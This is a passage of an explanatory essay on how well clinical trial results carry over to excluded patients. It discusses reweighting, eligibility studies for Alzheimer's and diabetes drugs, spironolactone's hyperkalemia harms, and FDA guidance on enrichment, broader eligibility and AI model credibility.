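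If a trial enrolled every type of patient but in the wrong proportions, statisticians can correct the average afterwards by weighting each patient by their type's share of the target population divided by its share of the trial. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the trial but 30% of the target population, group B makes up the rest of each, and the trial found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Each group A patient gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and each group B patient gets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is 0.22 SD, which is correct for the target population.

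The correction reduces precision because the result depends heavily on the few patients from group B. With these weights, a trial of 868 patients is about as precise as an unweighted trial of 340.

If the trial enrolled nobody from group B, the weight would be 0.7 / 0, which is undefined. Reweighting requires that every type of patient in the target population had some chance of being in the trial, a condition statisticians call positivity. Without it, researchers can only try out assumptions. If the effect in group B could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5 SD, the average effect in the target population could range from 0.08 to 0.5 SD.

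Real patients differ in dozens of ways, so researchers usually estimate the weights with a model that predicts who takes part in the trial. The model can only correct for characteristics recorded both in the trial and outside it. The choice of target population matters too. Quantify Research's *Randomized trials tell us what happened in the trial* describes a study that used Swedish registries to extend the results of the VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART trial to two populations: everyone who met the entry criteria, enrolled or not, and everyone whom doctors would consider for the treatments. Extending results to the second population is riskier because it may include types of patients whom the trial's criteria excluded entirely.

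PARADIGM-HF shows both the uses and the limits of reweighting. The trial compared sacubitril/valsartan, then a new heart failure drug, with enalapril, an older one. Before randomization, every patient took enalapril for two weeks and then the new drug for four to six weeks, and only those who tolerated both could continue. *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* (Desai, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) reports that 8,442 of the 10,521 patients who started this run-in reached randomization, so about 20% dropped out. Patients with low blood pressure, poor kidney function or more severe heart failure were more likely to leave.

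The researchers then gave extra weight to randomized patients who resembled the dropouts. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Sacubitril/Valsartan Combination Drug* (2017), this did not change the drug's advantage over enalapril for either death or the trial's main outcome. The trial included many people with low blood pressure or weak kidneys, so this is good evidence that the drug works in such patients if they can tolerate it. But every randomized patient had already tolerated both drugs for weeks, so no weighting could show how people who failed the run-in would fare if their doctors kept them on the drug.

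### Who is missing from the trials

Many researchers measure how narrow a trial was by applying its entry rules to ordinary patients and counting how many would qualify. For the new anti-amyloid antibodies for Alzheimer's, the counts are low. *Real‐World Patient Eligibility for Alzheimer's Disease Anti‐Amyloid Therapy* (2026) examined about 2,100 patients at seven Swedish memory clinics and found that 10.6% qualified for lecanemab and 11.5% for donanemab. In *Eligibility for amyloid targeting therapies among primary care patients with cognitive symptoms* (2026), 12.8% qualified for donanemab. Both studies used experts' recommendations for treating patients in practice, which differ from the trials' entry rules.

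In *Generalizability of trial criteria on amyloid-lowering therapy against Alzheimer's disease*, Claus, vom Hofe and colleagues (2025) applied the donanemab and lecanemab trials' own entry criteria to 968 residents of a Rotterdam suburb who had mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's dementia. About 15% would have qualified for the donanemab trial and 8% for the lecanemab trial.

For donanemab, about 60% of the people whose test scores were in the trial's range failed at least one other clinical criterion. Common reasons were cardiovascular disease, another neurological illness, depression or anxiety, and a lack of social support. Excluding people who probably had no amyloid in their brains raised the share ruled out to 76%, and excluding those with certain abnormalities on a brain scan, mostly damage to blood vessels, raised it to 85%. These figures leave out the trial's tau requirement,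 so the true share who qualified was probably lower.

The 15% figure understates how relevant the trial was, because about four in ten of the Rotterdam group probably had no amyloid and had little reason to take a drug that removes it. Among people who probably had amyloid and met the age and test-score limits, the clinical criteria would have excluded about half for donanemab and 78% for lecanemab. The lecanemab trial also required memory problems, which ruled out many people whose impairment was of another kind.

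Such percentages also depend on how many criteria the researchers apply. *Investigating patient eligibility for anti-amyloid monoclonal antibody treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, a study at an Austrian memory clinic, found that 61% of patients diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's disease or related mild impairment met lecanemab's age and test-score limits, before the other criteria were applied. *Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* cites an analysis of more than 125,000 cancer patients in Alberta, 38% of whom would have failed common trial criteria, most often because they were over 75.

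A low percentage of eligible patients matters only if the excluded patients respond differently. With the Alzheimer's drugs they might, because dementia in old age often has several causes at once. Claus and colleagues point out that an antibody tested in people with fairly pure Alzheimer's disease may do less for someone whose blood vessels are also damaged. No trial has shown whether it does less, or by how much.

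Written criteria are also only part of how trials select participants. Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of trials of Sodium-glucose Cotransporter-2 inhibitors*, compared 41,395 participants in 25 diabetes trials with 29,544 people in Wales whose doctors had prescribed the same class of drug. Dapagliflozin belongs to this class, though its trials were not among the 25. A typical trial would have admitted 31% of the Welsh patients, with a range of 2% to 76% across trials.

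In most of the trials, participants had 40% to 60% fewer other long-term illnesses than Welsh patients who met the same criteria. But the Welsh patients who met the criteria had only 10% to 20% fewer than those who didn't. So most of the difference came from factors other than the written criteria, such as whom doctors chose to invite or who felt well enough to attend repeated visits. A program that narrows or widens eligibility criteria has no direct control over these factors. For example, loosening the kidney criterion may bring in few patients with poor kidney function if nobody invites them.

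Four large trials that used prognostic enrichment and measured heart attacks, strokes and deaths were much closer to practice. Their participants had only about 20% fewer other illnesses than comparable Welsh patients and died or had cardiovascular events at similar or higher rates. Enrichment made these trials more like ordinary care because the patients most likely to have an event were also the ones with several illnesses. The trials may be less representative than this comparison suggests, since doctors may have avoided prescribing these drugs to their frailest patients, who would then be missing from the Welsh group as well.

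Older and broader comparisons found similar results. *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials* (2019) compared 116 trials for 22 conditions with the records of 2.3 million people and found that trial participants had about half as many additional illnesses per person. Still, in around half of the conditions, more than 30% of trial participants had at least two other illnesses. Patel and colleagues found that people over 85 rarely take part in UK clinical research and that their share is falling.

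Researchers also cannot recreate a trial's population just by applying its eligibility criteria to health records. *Translating evidence into practice* reports that doing so often did not make the selected patients more similar to the real participants. In one trial the criteria widened the difference in sex ratio, and in another they overcorrected it. This is another weakness of trial emulation, which begins with the same step.

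*Comparing clinical trial population representativeness to real-world populations* (Tan, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) covered 43,895 trials, 989 drugs, 286 conditions and nearly 5.7 million people in England. Even a comparison this large can't show whether a drug works less well in the people missing from trials, because that requires an estimate of the drug's effect in them.

### Cancer patients with a poor prognosis

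Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, tried to assess how well the results of 11 major cancer trials, all of which had found a benefit, apply to patients outside the trials. They used records from about 280 American cancer clinics and a method called TrialTranslator.

The researchers first trained a model to predict how soon a patient would die after a diagnosis of advanced cancer, using facts such as age, weight loss and blood test results. They then found patients who had received either of the treatments compared in a trial and met the trial's most basic criteria, and divided them into three equal groups by predicted risk. Within each group, they weighted the patients so that those on the two treatments resembled each other, then compared survival between the treatments.

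In the low-risk group, the new treatment's benefit was typically 2.3 months smaller than in the original trial. It was 4.2 months smaller in the medium-risk group and 5.7 months smaller in the high-risk group. The trials differed a good deal, as these four show:

| Trial and cancer | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA, lung* | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
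| KEYNOTE-189, lung | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| PALOMA-2, breast* | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| CHAARTED, prostate | −2.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

The figures are months gained in median survival or, for the trials with an asterisk, in median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died.

In FLAURA, the new drug extended the median time from 9.8 months to 16.8 in low-risk patients and from 4.5 to 7.8 in high-risk patients. It multiplied the median by about 1.7 in both groups, and high-risk patients gained less than half as many months because they had less time to extend. In PALOMA-2, both the absolute and relative effects were smaller in high-risk patients, with the factor falling from about 1.5 to about 1.2. In CHAARTED, it was the low-risk patients who seemed not to benefit. A rule that sicker patients respond less would therefore be wrong for at least some of these drugs.

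Part of the shortfall probably comes from the method. When Orcutt and colleagues applied each trial's full criteria without dividing patients by risk, the benefit was still 3.0 months smaller on average than in the real trials, and only five of the 11 hazard ratios fell within the original confidence intervals. Some patients in the control group later switched to the new treatment, which hides some of its benefit. Records were also incomplete, and more than half of the patients had no score for general fitness at diagnosis, one of the better predictors of survival.

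The comparison between risk groups is harder to dismiss, because the same weaknesses affect all three groups. It would still mislead if doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment differed for very sick patients. Orcutt and colleagues tested their method on partly simulated data in which they knew the right answer. It was accurate when every kind of patient could have received either treatment and the records contained everything that influenced the choice. When either condition failed, the estimates were biased, and larger samples made things worse by narrowing the confidence intervals around the wrong number.

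Their study also offers evidence on whether entry criteria are responsible. More than 90% of low-risk patients met the trials' full criteria, compared with about 60% of high-risk patients. Yet restricting the analysis to patients who met the criteria changed the gain in median survival by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. Orcutt and colleagues conclude that prognosis predicts benefit better than eligibility does. Three months is a loose standard, since high-risk patients gained no more than three months in total in seven of the 11 trials. But the conclusion fits the Welsh diabetes data, where most of the selection also happened outside the written rules.

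It also suggests that an optimizer could use a good mortality model to exclude high-risk patients directly. Scoring cohorts by months gained would favor doing so, and the exclusion would be more thorough than under the old criteria.

### Evidence that effects carry over

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity* (2023), in which Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues analyzed individual participants' records from 120 randomized industry trials, covering 128,331 people and more than 20 conditions. They found no sign that a drug's effect was larger or smaller in participants who had more illnesses besides the one being treated. They also found no sign of a difference for the six most common additional illnesses in each condition, or for measurements such as kidney function and body mass index.

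Only some of these null results are informative. For the diabetes drugs in the Welsh study, the data rule out all but a tiny change in the effect on blood sugar. Each additional illness weakened that effect by at most 2% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. For steroids in asthma, the interval was so wide that one additional illness could have reduced the effect by half of that difference or increased it by more than the full difference.

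The same diabetes drugs lowered blood sugar by 0.56 units less at age 80 than at 50, while the smallest important difference is 4 units. Testing only whether age changes the effect would show that it does, but a doctor could still ignore a difference this small.

Few participants in the study had more than three additional illnesses, and those who did had been well enough to enter a trial. Most outcomes were measurements such as blood pressure or symptom scores, and few were deaths. The study supports applying trial results to patients with a moderate amount of other disease, who are a large group, but it provides little evidence about the very frail.

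A drug's net benefit can vary between patients even when its effect on the disease is the same. Hanlon and colleagues give the example of patients who take two drugs against blood clots after a heart attack. People who also have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, are more likely than others to die of heart disease, which makes the second drug more valuable to them. But they are also more likely to die of something else before it can help. The right choice may therefore differ for them, even though the drug works just as well.

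Trial Pathfinder also found modest differences at most between stricter and looser selection criteria for lung cancer trials, and Murphy and colleagues found the same for run-ins in cardiovascular trials.

The winner's curse is also a good reason to distrust reports that a drug works in one subgroup and not in another. In PRAISE, a heart failure trial in the 1990s, amlodipine appeared to cut deaths by almost half among patients whose disease did not come from blocked arteries. The investigators ran a second trial in just those patients, and the drug didn't reduce deaths.

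Who enters a trial often matters less than critics suppose when the exclusions are ordinary ones, which investigators choose out of caution or habit. But a program searching for likely responders is looking for characteristics that change the drug's effect. If it finds real ones, the trial's average effect will carry over badly to the target population, because the two populations now differ in those characteristics. The average will carry over well if the program finds only noise, but then the exclusions will have served no purpose. Evidence that effects are usually stable makes this second outcome more likely.

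### Harms among the patients left out

Even if a drug's benefits are the same outside the trial, its harms may not be. Investigators exclude people who have weak kidneys or a history of bleeding, or who take several other medicines, partly because they expect these people to have more side effects. The excluded patients are therefore the ones most likely to be harmed.

Enrichment also makes trials smaller, which makes rare harms easier to miss, even among patients like those enrolled. In the trial of group A alone, 84 people take the drug. If it causes a serious reaction in one patient in 100, there is a 43% chance that none of the 84 will have one. With 434 people on the drug, as in the unselected trial, that chance is about 1%.

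The best-known case of harm outside a trial involves spironolactone. In 1999 the RALES trial showed that the drug reduced deaths by 30% in people with severe heart failure. Spironolactone also makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalemia) can stop the heart. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, severe hyperkalemia was rare in the trial, with 14 cases (2%) on the drug and 10 (1%) on placebo. But RALES excluded people with high potassium or markedly poor kidney function.

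David Juurlink and colleagues (2004) found that prescriptions for older heart failure patients in Ontario rose sharply as soon as the trial's results came out. Between 1994 and 2001, hospital admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 patients, and deaths linked to it from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Admissions for heart failure and deaths from all causes did not fall significantly, although the trial would have led doctors to expect a decline.

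*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* attributes much of the hyperkalemia to doctors using spironolactone badly. It cites an American study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of the patients had kidney or potassium values that would have excluded them from the trial. On this account, the trial's safety figures were right for patients who met its entry criteria, but doctors ignored those criteria when prescribing the drug.

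That seems correct, but it hardly counts against the worry about external validity. The trial's 2% was accurate for one group, and doctors gave the drug to another group for which there was no figure. Later data suggest how different that group can be. In *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization*, people with chronic kidney disease who took spironolactone went to hospital with hyperkalemia at a rate of 55 per 1,000 a year, compared with 19 among those who didn't take it. Doctors had chosen who got the drug, so sicker patients could explain some of the gap, but the risk also rose with the dose. *Spironolactone Plus Full-Dose ACE Inhibition in Patients with Idiopathic Membranous Nephropathy* gives a similar warning about using the drug to treat kidney disease, where most studies had also left out people with moderately impaired kidneys.

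The PARADIGM-HF run-in raises the same problem within a trial's own criteria. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* reports that after randomization, 14.0% of patients on sacubitril/valsartan had symptoms of low blood pressure, compared with 9.2% on enalapril. Those percentages describe only people who had already taken both drugs without serious trouble. According to *“Real World” Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients*, their kidney function and potassium had to be satisfactory at each step, and before randomization they needed a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of at least 95 and no symptoms of low pressure.

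About 10% of patients dropped out while taking the new drug in the run-in, for various reasons. If all of them had left because of low blood pressure, the rate of low blood pressure among people starting the drug would be about 23% instead of 14%, so the true rate must be between the two. *Paradigm-HF*, a critical commentary, concludes that doctors should expect more of their own patients to have trouble with the drug than the trial reported. The finding that the drug saves lives in those who can take it still stands, but the trial's benefit and side-effect figures apply to patients who have got through the first two months, whereas doctors have to decide about patients who haven't started.

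It is less clear whether run-ins usually hide side effects. Murphy and colleagues compared trials with and without run-ins and found no significant difference in how often the drug made patients stop treatment because of adverse events. But their estimate was imprecise, and it combined run-ins on the drug with run-ins on placebo, which can't exclude people who react badly to the drug.

A broader comparison, *Assessing trial representativeness using Serious Adverse Events* (Hanlon, Butterly, Shah and colleagues, 2022), does find that trial participants come to less harm than ordinary patients. It covered hundreds of trials for 21 conditions. Most serious adverse events in a trial are deaths or hospital stays, whatever the cause, so the researchers could compare their rates with those of deaths and hospital stays in the general population of patients. Participants had fewer serious adverse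 events than expected for their age and sex, and differences in the number of illnesses explained only part of the gap. In the later Welsh study, rates in most of the diabetes trials were often between a quarter and a half of those in ordinary patients of the same age and sex.

Most of those events were unrelated to the drugs. They show that trial participants are less frail than other patients, in ways a list of diagnoses doesn't capture. A side effect such as a drop in blood pressure may only bother a sturdy patient but cause a frail one to fall and break a hip.

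The Alzheimer's antibodies pose a particular danger to the excluded patients. Claus and colleagues note that people with cardiovascular disease may have a higher risk of brain swelling and bleeding on these drugs. They are also more likely to have a stroke, and doctors can't safely give the usual clot-dissolving treatment to someone taking an antibody. A trial with few of these patients would probably record few such cases, if any.

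### What later data can repair

Selecting a narrow cohort can leave doctors with a wrong estimate of the average benefit, no data on harms in the excluded patients, and no way to tell who should not take the drug. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

A wrong average matters most to a health service or insurer that pays for everyone. If the trial enrolled at least some patients of each type, reweighting can correct the average without another trial. This is a reason to admit a few hundred patients whom an optimizer would leave out, even if they are too few to produce a separate result for their group.

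Health records can fill in some of the missing safety data once the drug is in use, as they did for spironolactone, but they reveal a harm only after patients have suffered it. Hyperkalemia was easier to detect because it shows up in a blood test and doctors already knew spironolactone could cause it. Records are much worse at revealing that a drug slightly raises the risk of something the patients already die of, such as heart failure, because doctors will blame the disease.

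To decide who should not take a drug, doctors need to know its benefit and its harm in the same patients. Records seldom give a trustworthy estimate of benefit; the Mayo Clinic emulation, for example, made dapagliflozin look harmful. Randomized data can give both. A later trial of spironolactone, TOPCAT, enrolled people with a different form of heart failure, some of whom had quite poor kidney function. *Hyperkalemia in heart failure* reports that treating 100 of these patients could be expected to prevent nine of the deaths and other events that the trial counted, while 27 patients would have to stop the drug because of hyperkalemia.

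The doctor and the patient can weigh those numbers, but the numbers don't settle the matter. Stopping a drug is less serious than dying, and a cautious doctor with good laboratory support might accept the trade. Nobody has either number for the 80-year-old in the heart-failure story, because the trial excluded patients with kidneys like his.

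## What regulators accept and what they ask for

The FDA's guidance would not have required the sponsor to enroll the 80-year-old. The agency gives most of its advice on choosing trial patients in guidance documents, which describe its current thinking but don't bind sponsors or the agency itself. In these documents, "should" means that something is recommended, not required. Although the FDA is concerned about generalizability, its 2019 guidance on enrichment leaves the decision to enrich largely to the sponsor.

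Sponsors still have good reason to follow the advice, since the FDA wrote it and will later judge their applications. The agency also wants them to discuss any enrichment plan with its staff early in development.

### Two questions for the sponsor

The FDA asks sponsors to consider whether their selection method identifies the patients who should later get the drug. A predictive marker measured before treatment can do this if doctors can run the same test, but selecting people who have already responded to the drug does not.

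The agency accepts trials of known responders anyway. It argues that ordinary trials don't identify responders either, since a drug approved for everybody also goes to many people it doesn't help. Not knowing who will respond matters little for a painkiller, because patients can quickly tell whether it works, but it matters more for a drug that prevents heart attacks, because nobody can tell which patients would have had one without it.

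Sponsors should also ask whether the drug might help people outside the group they studied. The FDA expects to know less about those people, but its standards allow it to approve a drug on evidence "primarily or even solely" from an enriched population. It can request further studies after approval. The agency adds that trials in unselected patients overcome variation in response by enrolling enough people, without addressing who responds.

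That is a fair argument for choosing enrichment over a trial that never measures the marker. It is a weaker argument for choosing enrichment over a stratified trial, which can show who responds and also gives doctors some evidence about the patients enrichment would exclude.

### When to study marker-negative patients

How much the FDA wants to know about excluded patients depends on why the sponsor excluded them. If the sponsor did so to reduce variability, the FDA ordinarily doesn't expect a study of them. It has also generally accepted prognostic enrichment without requiring trials in lower-risk patients, because adding those patients could make a trial impractically large.

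For predictive enrichment, by contrast, the FDA encourages sponsors to include some marker-negative patients in most trials meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works. It makes an exception if earlier studies have shown that these patients don't respond, or if the biology makes a response implausible. An antibiotic trial, for example, needn't study infections by an organism known to resist the drug. If the drug is seriously toxic, sponsors need less evidence to leave marker-negative patients out.

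To decide how thoroughly to study them, the FDA weighs five considerations:

- what the drug does for marker-positive patients, from relieving symptoms to prolonging life
- the drug's risks, especially any that marker-negative patients would share
- whether individual patients can tell that the drug is helping them
- the relative sizes of the marker-positive and marker-negative groups
- how much doctors and patients will want to use the drug in marker-negative patients, which depends partly on the alternatives

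Most of these would favour studying heart failure patients with a low level of the protein. If the drug prevents deaths, doctors will be tempted to prescribe it widely, and patients may take it for years without being able to tell whether it helps.

The FDA gives particular attention to a drug for which only 10% of patients are marker-positive and the other 90% are not known to benefit. If many of the 90% take the drug, the harm to them could outweigh the benefit to the rest. The agency says sponsors should assess the benefit in marker-negative patients in such cases and communicate the findings. For example, suppose the drug improves marker-positive patients by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), does nothing for the others, and has a treatment burden of 0.1 SD for everyone who takes it. Treating only the marker-positive patients gains 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.04 SD per person with the disease.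 Treating all the marker-negative patients as well loses 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09 SD. The drug therefore does more harm than good overall if more than about 44% of marker-negative patients take it.

The sponsor sets the size of a trial's marker-negative group separately, so the group can be small, but the FDA acknowledges that it will usually be too small for a definite answer. Suppose the sponsor in the running example added 50 group B patients per arm to its 168-patient trial in group A. The 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect in group B would extend about 0.39 SD either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.1 SD, the true effect, would be compatible with anything from moderate harm to a benefit almost as large as group A's. The trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that the two groups respond differently. Still, 50 people from group B would have taken the drug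 under observation, and statisticians could reweight the results to estimate the average effect in the target population.

The evidence doesn't have to come from the pivotal trial; earlier clinical studies or laboratory work may be enough. If the drug is an important advance for marker-positive patients, the FDA thinks it would generally be unreasonable to delay approval because of limited data on marker-negative patients. A sponsor that leaves them out therefore takes a fairly small risk, at least if the drug works well.

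### What belongs on the label

The FDA wants the label to describe how the sponsor enriched the trial and how that limits the results. If the trial enrolled only marker-positive patients, doctors would usually have to test patients before prescribing the drug. The agency would normally clear or approve a specific test for this, called a companion diagnostic. After prognostic enrichment, the approved use has usually matched the population studied, and the label should also note which populations the trial did not study.

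Donanemab's label doesn't meet that last recommendation, because it doesn't state that the pivotal trial excluded people with little or no tau. The FDA's reasons for the broad indication don't explain this omission.

The guidance treats run-ins similarly. The FDA wants labels to describe what happened during these screening periods before randomization. In two large trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug, some patients left during the run-in because they couldn't tolerate the drug, and some of those patients died. The drug benefited the randomized patients, but it looked easier to tolerate than it would be for someone just starting it.

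### Searching for responders during a trial

The agency asks sponsors that test more than one group to strictly control the risk of a false positive. A trial that tests a drug in all patients and again in marker-positive patients has two chances of producing one. The sponsor has to either split the usual 5% error rate between the tests, for instance 4% for all patients and 1% for the marker-positive group, or fix the order of the tests in advance.

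This limits false claims that the drug works at all, but doesn't show that it works in everyone. The 868-patient trial of groups A and B has a 90% chance of a significant overall result, even though group B gains only 0.1 SD. The FDA therefore wants anyone interpreting such a result to also consider the size of the effect in marker-negative patients.

Adaptive enrichment lets a sponsor change whom it enrolls during a trial if it planned the change beforehand. The FDA's examples are stopping enrollment of marker-negative patients if an interim analysis shows that they respond much less, changing the entry criteria to bring in more of a group that seems to respond better, and adjusting the marker's cutoff. Looking at results by treatment arm partway through usually requires a statistical correction, but changing the entry criteria requires no further correction as long as the final analysis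 includes every randomized patient in the originally planned sample. The average effect then describes a mixture of the broad early enrollment and the narrower later one.

The FDA cautiously welcomes the adaptive signature design, which uses one part of a trial to identify which kinds of patients respond and another part to test that finding. It suggests that an independent group do the search, so that nobody running the trial learns the results early.

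These rules apply to searches of the trial's own data. A sponsor may also look for a promising subgroup in earlier trials and then run a new trial in that subgroup alone. The FDA accepts this as a basis for enrichment, and its guidance specifies no correction for the number of subgroups the sponsor examined first. This is reasonable as far as false positives are concerned, because the new trial tests the subgroup on different patients. But it means the strictest rules do not apply to the kind of search the heart-failure program carried out.

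### Trials against another drug

In a trial against placebo, a badly chosen marker makes success less likely but doesn't increase the chance of falsely concluding that the drug works. It can increase that chance in a noninferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If the marker selects patients in whom the existing drug does little, a useless new drug will seem to perform almost as well.

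Suppose an existing drug beat placebo by 0.4 SD in its own trials, and the margin for a new drug is 0.2 SD, meaning it passes if its trial shows it is less than 0.2 SD worse than the existing one. An inert drug would almost certainly fail in patients like those in the earlier trials. In a cohort where the existing drug's effect is only 0.1 SD, the inert drug would have about a 31% chance of passing with 434 patients per arm and about 61% with 1,000. A larger trial makes this error more likely because the inert drug really is within the margin in these patients.

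A program set to maximize approval odds could select such a cohort without anyone intending it. The FDA warns that poor patient selection can lead to false conclusions of noninferiority, and advises sponsors to use entry criteria similar to those in the existing drug's earlier trials. Reviewers can check whether sponsors did this by comparing the two sets of criteria.

Sponsors can also give a new drug an advantage by enrolling only people who did not respond to the old one. In the FDA's example, 90% of patients respond to the new drug and 80% to the old, and a trial in unselected patients needs about 600 people to detect the difference. If the trial enrolls only people who did not respond to the old drug, and half of them respond to the new one, fewer than 40 may be enough.

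The agency considers this design useful when doctors need an option for those patients, but it doesn't accept the result as evidence that the new drug is better in general. In most cases, it also requires the trial to randomize some of the patients back to the old drug, because people sometimes respond to a treatment that failed before. In one trial of captopril for severe high blood pressure, about a quarter of the patients who went back on their failed combination of drugs responded to it. Without that comparison, the investigators could have credited such responses to captopril.

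### Broader entry criteria

The FDA has separate guidance on making trial populations more representative, which Congress called for in 2017. The agency published the first version, *Enhancing the Diversity of Clinical Trial Populations*, in November 2020. It issued the current version, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, as final guidance in December 2025.

Some of the changes are in the wording. The agency wanted to increase enrollment of "underrepresented populations" in 2020 and of "a representative population" in 2025. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that references to diversity are gone. The newer version still covers sex, race, ethnicity and age, along with organ damage, other illnesses, disability and extremes of weight.

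The FDA appears to have kept most of its advice on entry criteria. It still observes that sponsors copy exclusions from earlier protocols without good reason. It wants them to reconsider the restrictive criteria of Phase II trials before Phase III, and to avoid automatically excluding people who are elderly, very thin or obese, or who have several illnesses. Even in an enriched trial, criteria should remain "as broad and representative as possible", according to the text quoted in McCool's *FDA guidance on clinical trial participation highlights eligibility reform and expanded access*. A sponsor can base its main analysis on the enriched group and enroll a broader population for a secondary analysis.

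The FDA's 2020 version also explained how to narrow an exclusion. If a drug is too risky only for people with advanced heart failure, the protocol should exclude them and admit patients with milder disease. The agency encouraged sponsors to study early how older people and people with kidney or liver damage process a drug, because finding a suitable dose may remove the need to exclude them later.

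Applied to the heart-failure program's cohort, the enrichment and participation guidance would support some criteria and question others:

| Entry criterion | The FDA's likely position |
|---|---|
| Under 70 | Needs a strong clinical or scientific justification |
| Healthy kidneys | Acceptable if needed for safety, but should loosen as dosing data arrive |
| Hospital stay in the past six months | Generally acceptable as prognostic enrichment |
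| Steady results on two visits | Generally acceptable as a way to reduce variability |
| High level of the protein | Acceptable, but include some patients with low levels unless they are known not to respond |

The sponsor could defend even the age limit. In both versions of its guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to check whether each exclusion is needed to protect participants "or to achieve the study objectives". If the objective is to show that the drug works, a sponsor could argue that any criterion that substantially raises the trial's power is needed, and cite the program's output as the justification.

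King & Spalding notes that in the 2025 guidance, the FDA wants sponsors to look for differences between groups of patients but doesn't explain how it will tell real differences from chance. The firm adds that the FDA doesn't say how relying on an enriched population affects the assessment of a drug's safety.

### Diversity action plans

For a time, it looked as if sponsors would have to set enrollment targets. A law passed in December 2022 requires diversity action plans for most pivotal trials, with goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in June 2024. According to the Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment*, sponsors of multinational programs would have had to set goals for the whole study and account for the need to represent the Americans who would use the drug.

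The law applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. The December 2025 document is not that guidance and doesn't require plans. King & Spalding call the agency's earlier documents on diversity "now-obsolete". At the end of 2025, the requirement was still in the statute, but the FDA was not enforcing it.

Even a strict requirement would have done little to prevent many of the relevant exclusions, because a sponsor could match the target population's age, sex and race exactly and still enroll only marker-positive patients with healthy kidneys. An age target would at least have made it harder to exclude everyone over 70.

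### Cancer trials

The FDA gave more specific advice for cancer trials in three guidances it finalized on July 27, 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*). One covers performance status, a score for how well patients manage ordinary daily tasks. Many trials admit only people with good scores, and the FDA recommends admitting a wider range. The final text discusses how less fit patients may affect sample size and the number who stay in the trial.

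Another guidance covers laboratory values. Many African Americans have an inherited trait that lowers their count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, without making infection more likely. A trial that requires a high minimum count will exclude some of them without making anybody safer. The remaining guidance concerns washout periods, the time a patient must spend off one treatment before starting another. The FDA wants a reason for these periods that is specific to the disease and the drug.

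The FDA's performance guidance conflicts with choosing patients to improve the odds of approval. Given the results of Orcutt and colleagues, a program that scores cohorts by months gained would tend to exclude patients with a poor prognosis, while the FDA wants sponsors to consider admitting more of them, even if that means a larger sample.

Another draft, the FDA's *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), covers the first studies of cancer drugs in people. It dates from November 2026 and is open for comment until January 11, 2027. The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026) reports that the agency generally recommends against an upper age limit, and recommends fixed washout periods only when there is a scientific reason for them. The agency also wants sponsors to consider people whose cancer has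 spread to the brain and people with HIV or hepatitis.

The draft still recommends some exclusions, but they should suit the drug. For conventional small-molecule drugs, it suggests a minimum kidney filtration rate of 60 millilitres a minute, which would exclude many older patients. For large biological drugs, it suggests a minimum of 30.

Criteria in these early studies also affect what software can later learn. If nobody over 70 took part, a program has no direct data on how the drug affects people that age. It must either extrapolate from younger patients or exclude the older ones.

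### Oversight of AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about drugs. It proposes seven steps for judging a model's credibility. The sponsor first states the question it wants answered and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. The sponsor then assesses model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The last four steps are to plan suitable tests of the model, run them, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

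One example in the draft concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Because of this risk, participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The FDA rates the model's risk as high because the decision would depend on the model alone and a mistake could endanger someone's life. The model would affect how participants are monitored, not who may enter the trial.

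The heart-failure program's model risk is harder to rate. If the question is whether the drug works in the enrolled patients, the randomized trial supplies the answer, so the program has very little influence and its model risk would seem low. If the question is whether patients with low levels of the protein can be left out, the program may be the only evidence, and the risk looks much higher. Since the sponsor writes the question, it could choose the one with the lower risk. It might also argue that the guidance doesn't apply at all, because the program only helped design the trial and the application rests on the trial's data.

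Most of the FDA's requests in the draft concern accuracy and data quality, such as whether the training data suit the intended use and how the model performs on separate test data. The FDA also asks sponsors to describe any loss function, the quantity that a model is trained to minimize. For a program that predicts trial success, this would be some measure of prediction error. The search that uses those predictions has a different objective, which is to find the highest predicted success. A sponsor could document the predictor fully and test it well without disclosing or defending the search's objective.

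The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. These include human-centric design, a clear context of use and performance checks in proportion to risk. Human-centric design arguably rules out an objective with no term for patients' benefit, but the principles are short and general and give reviewers no test for this.

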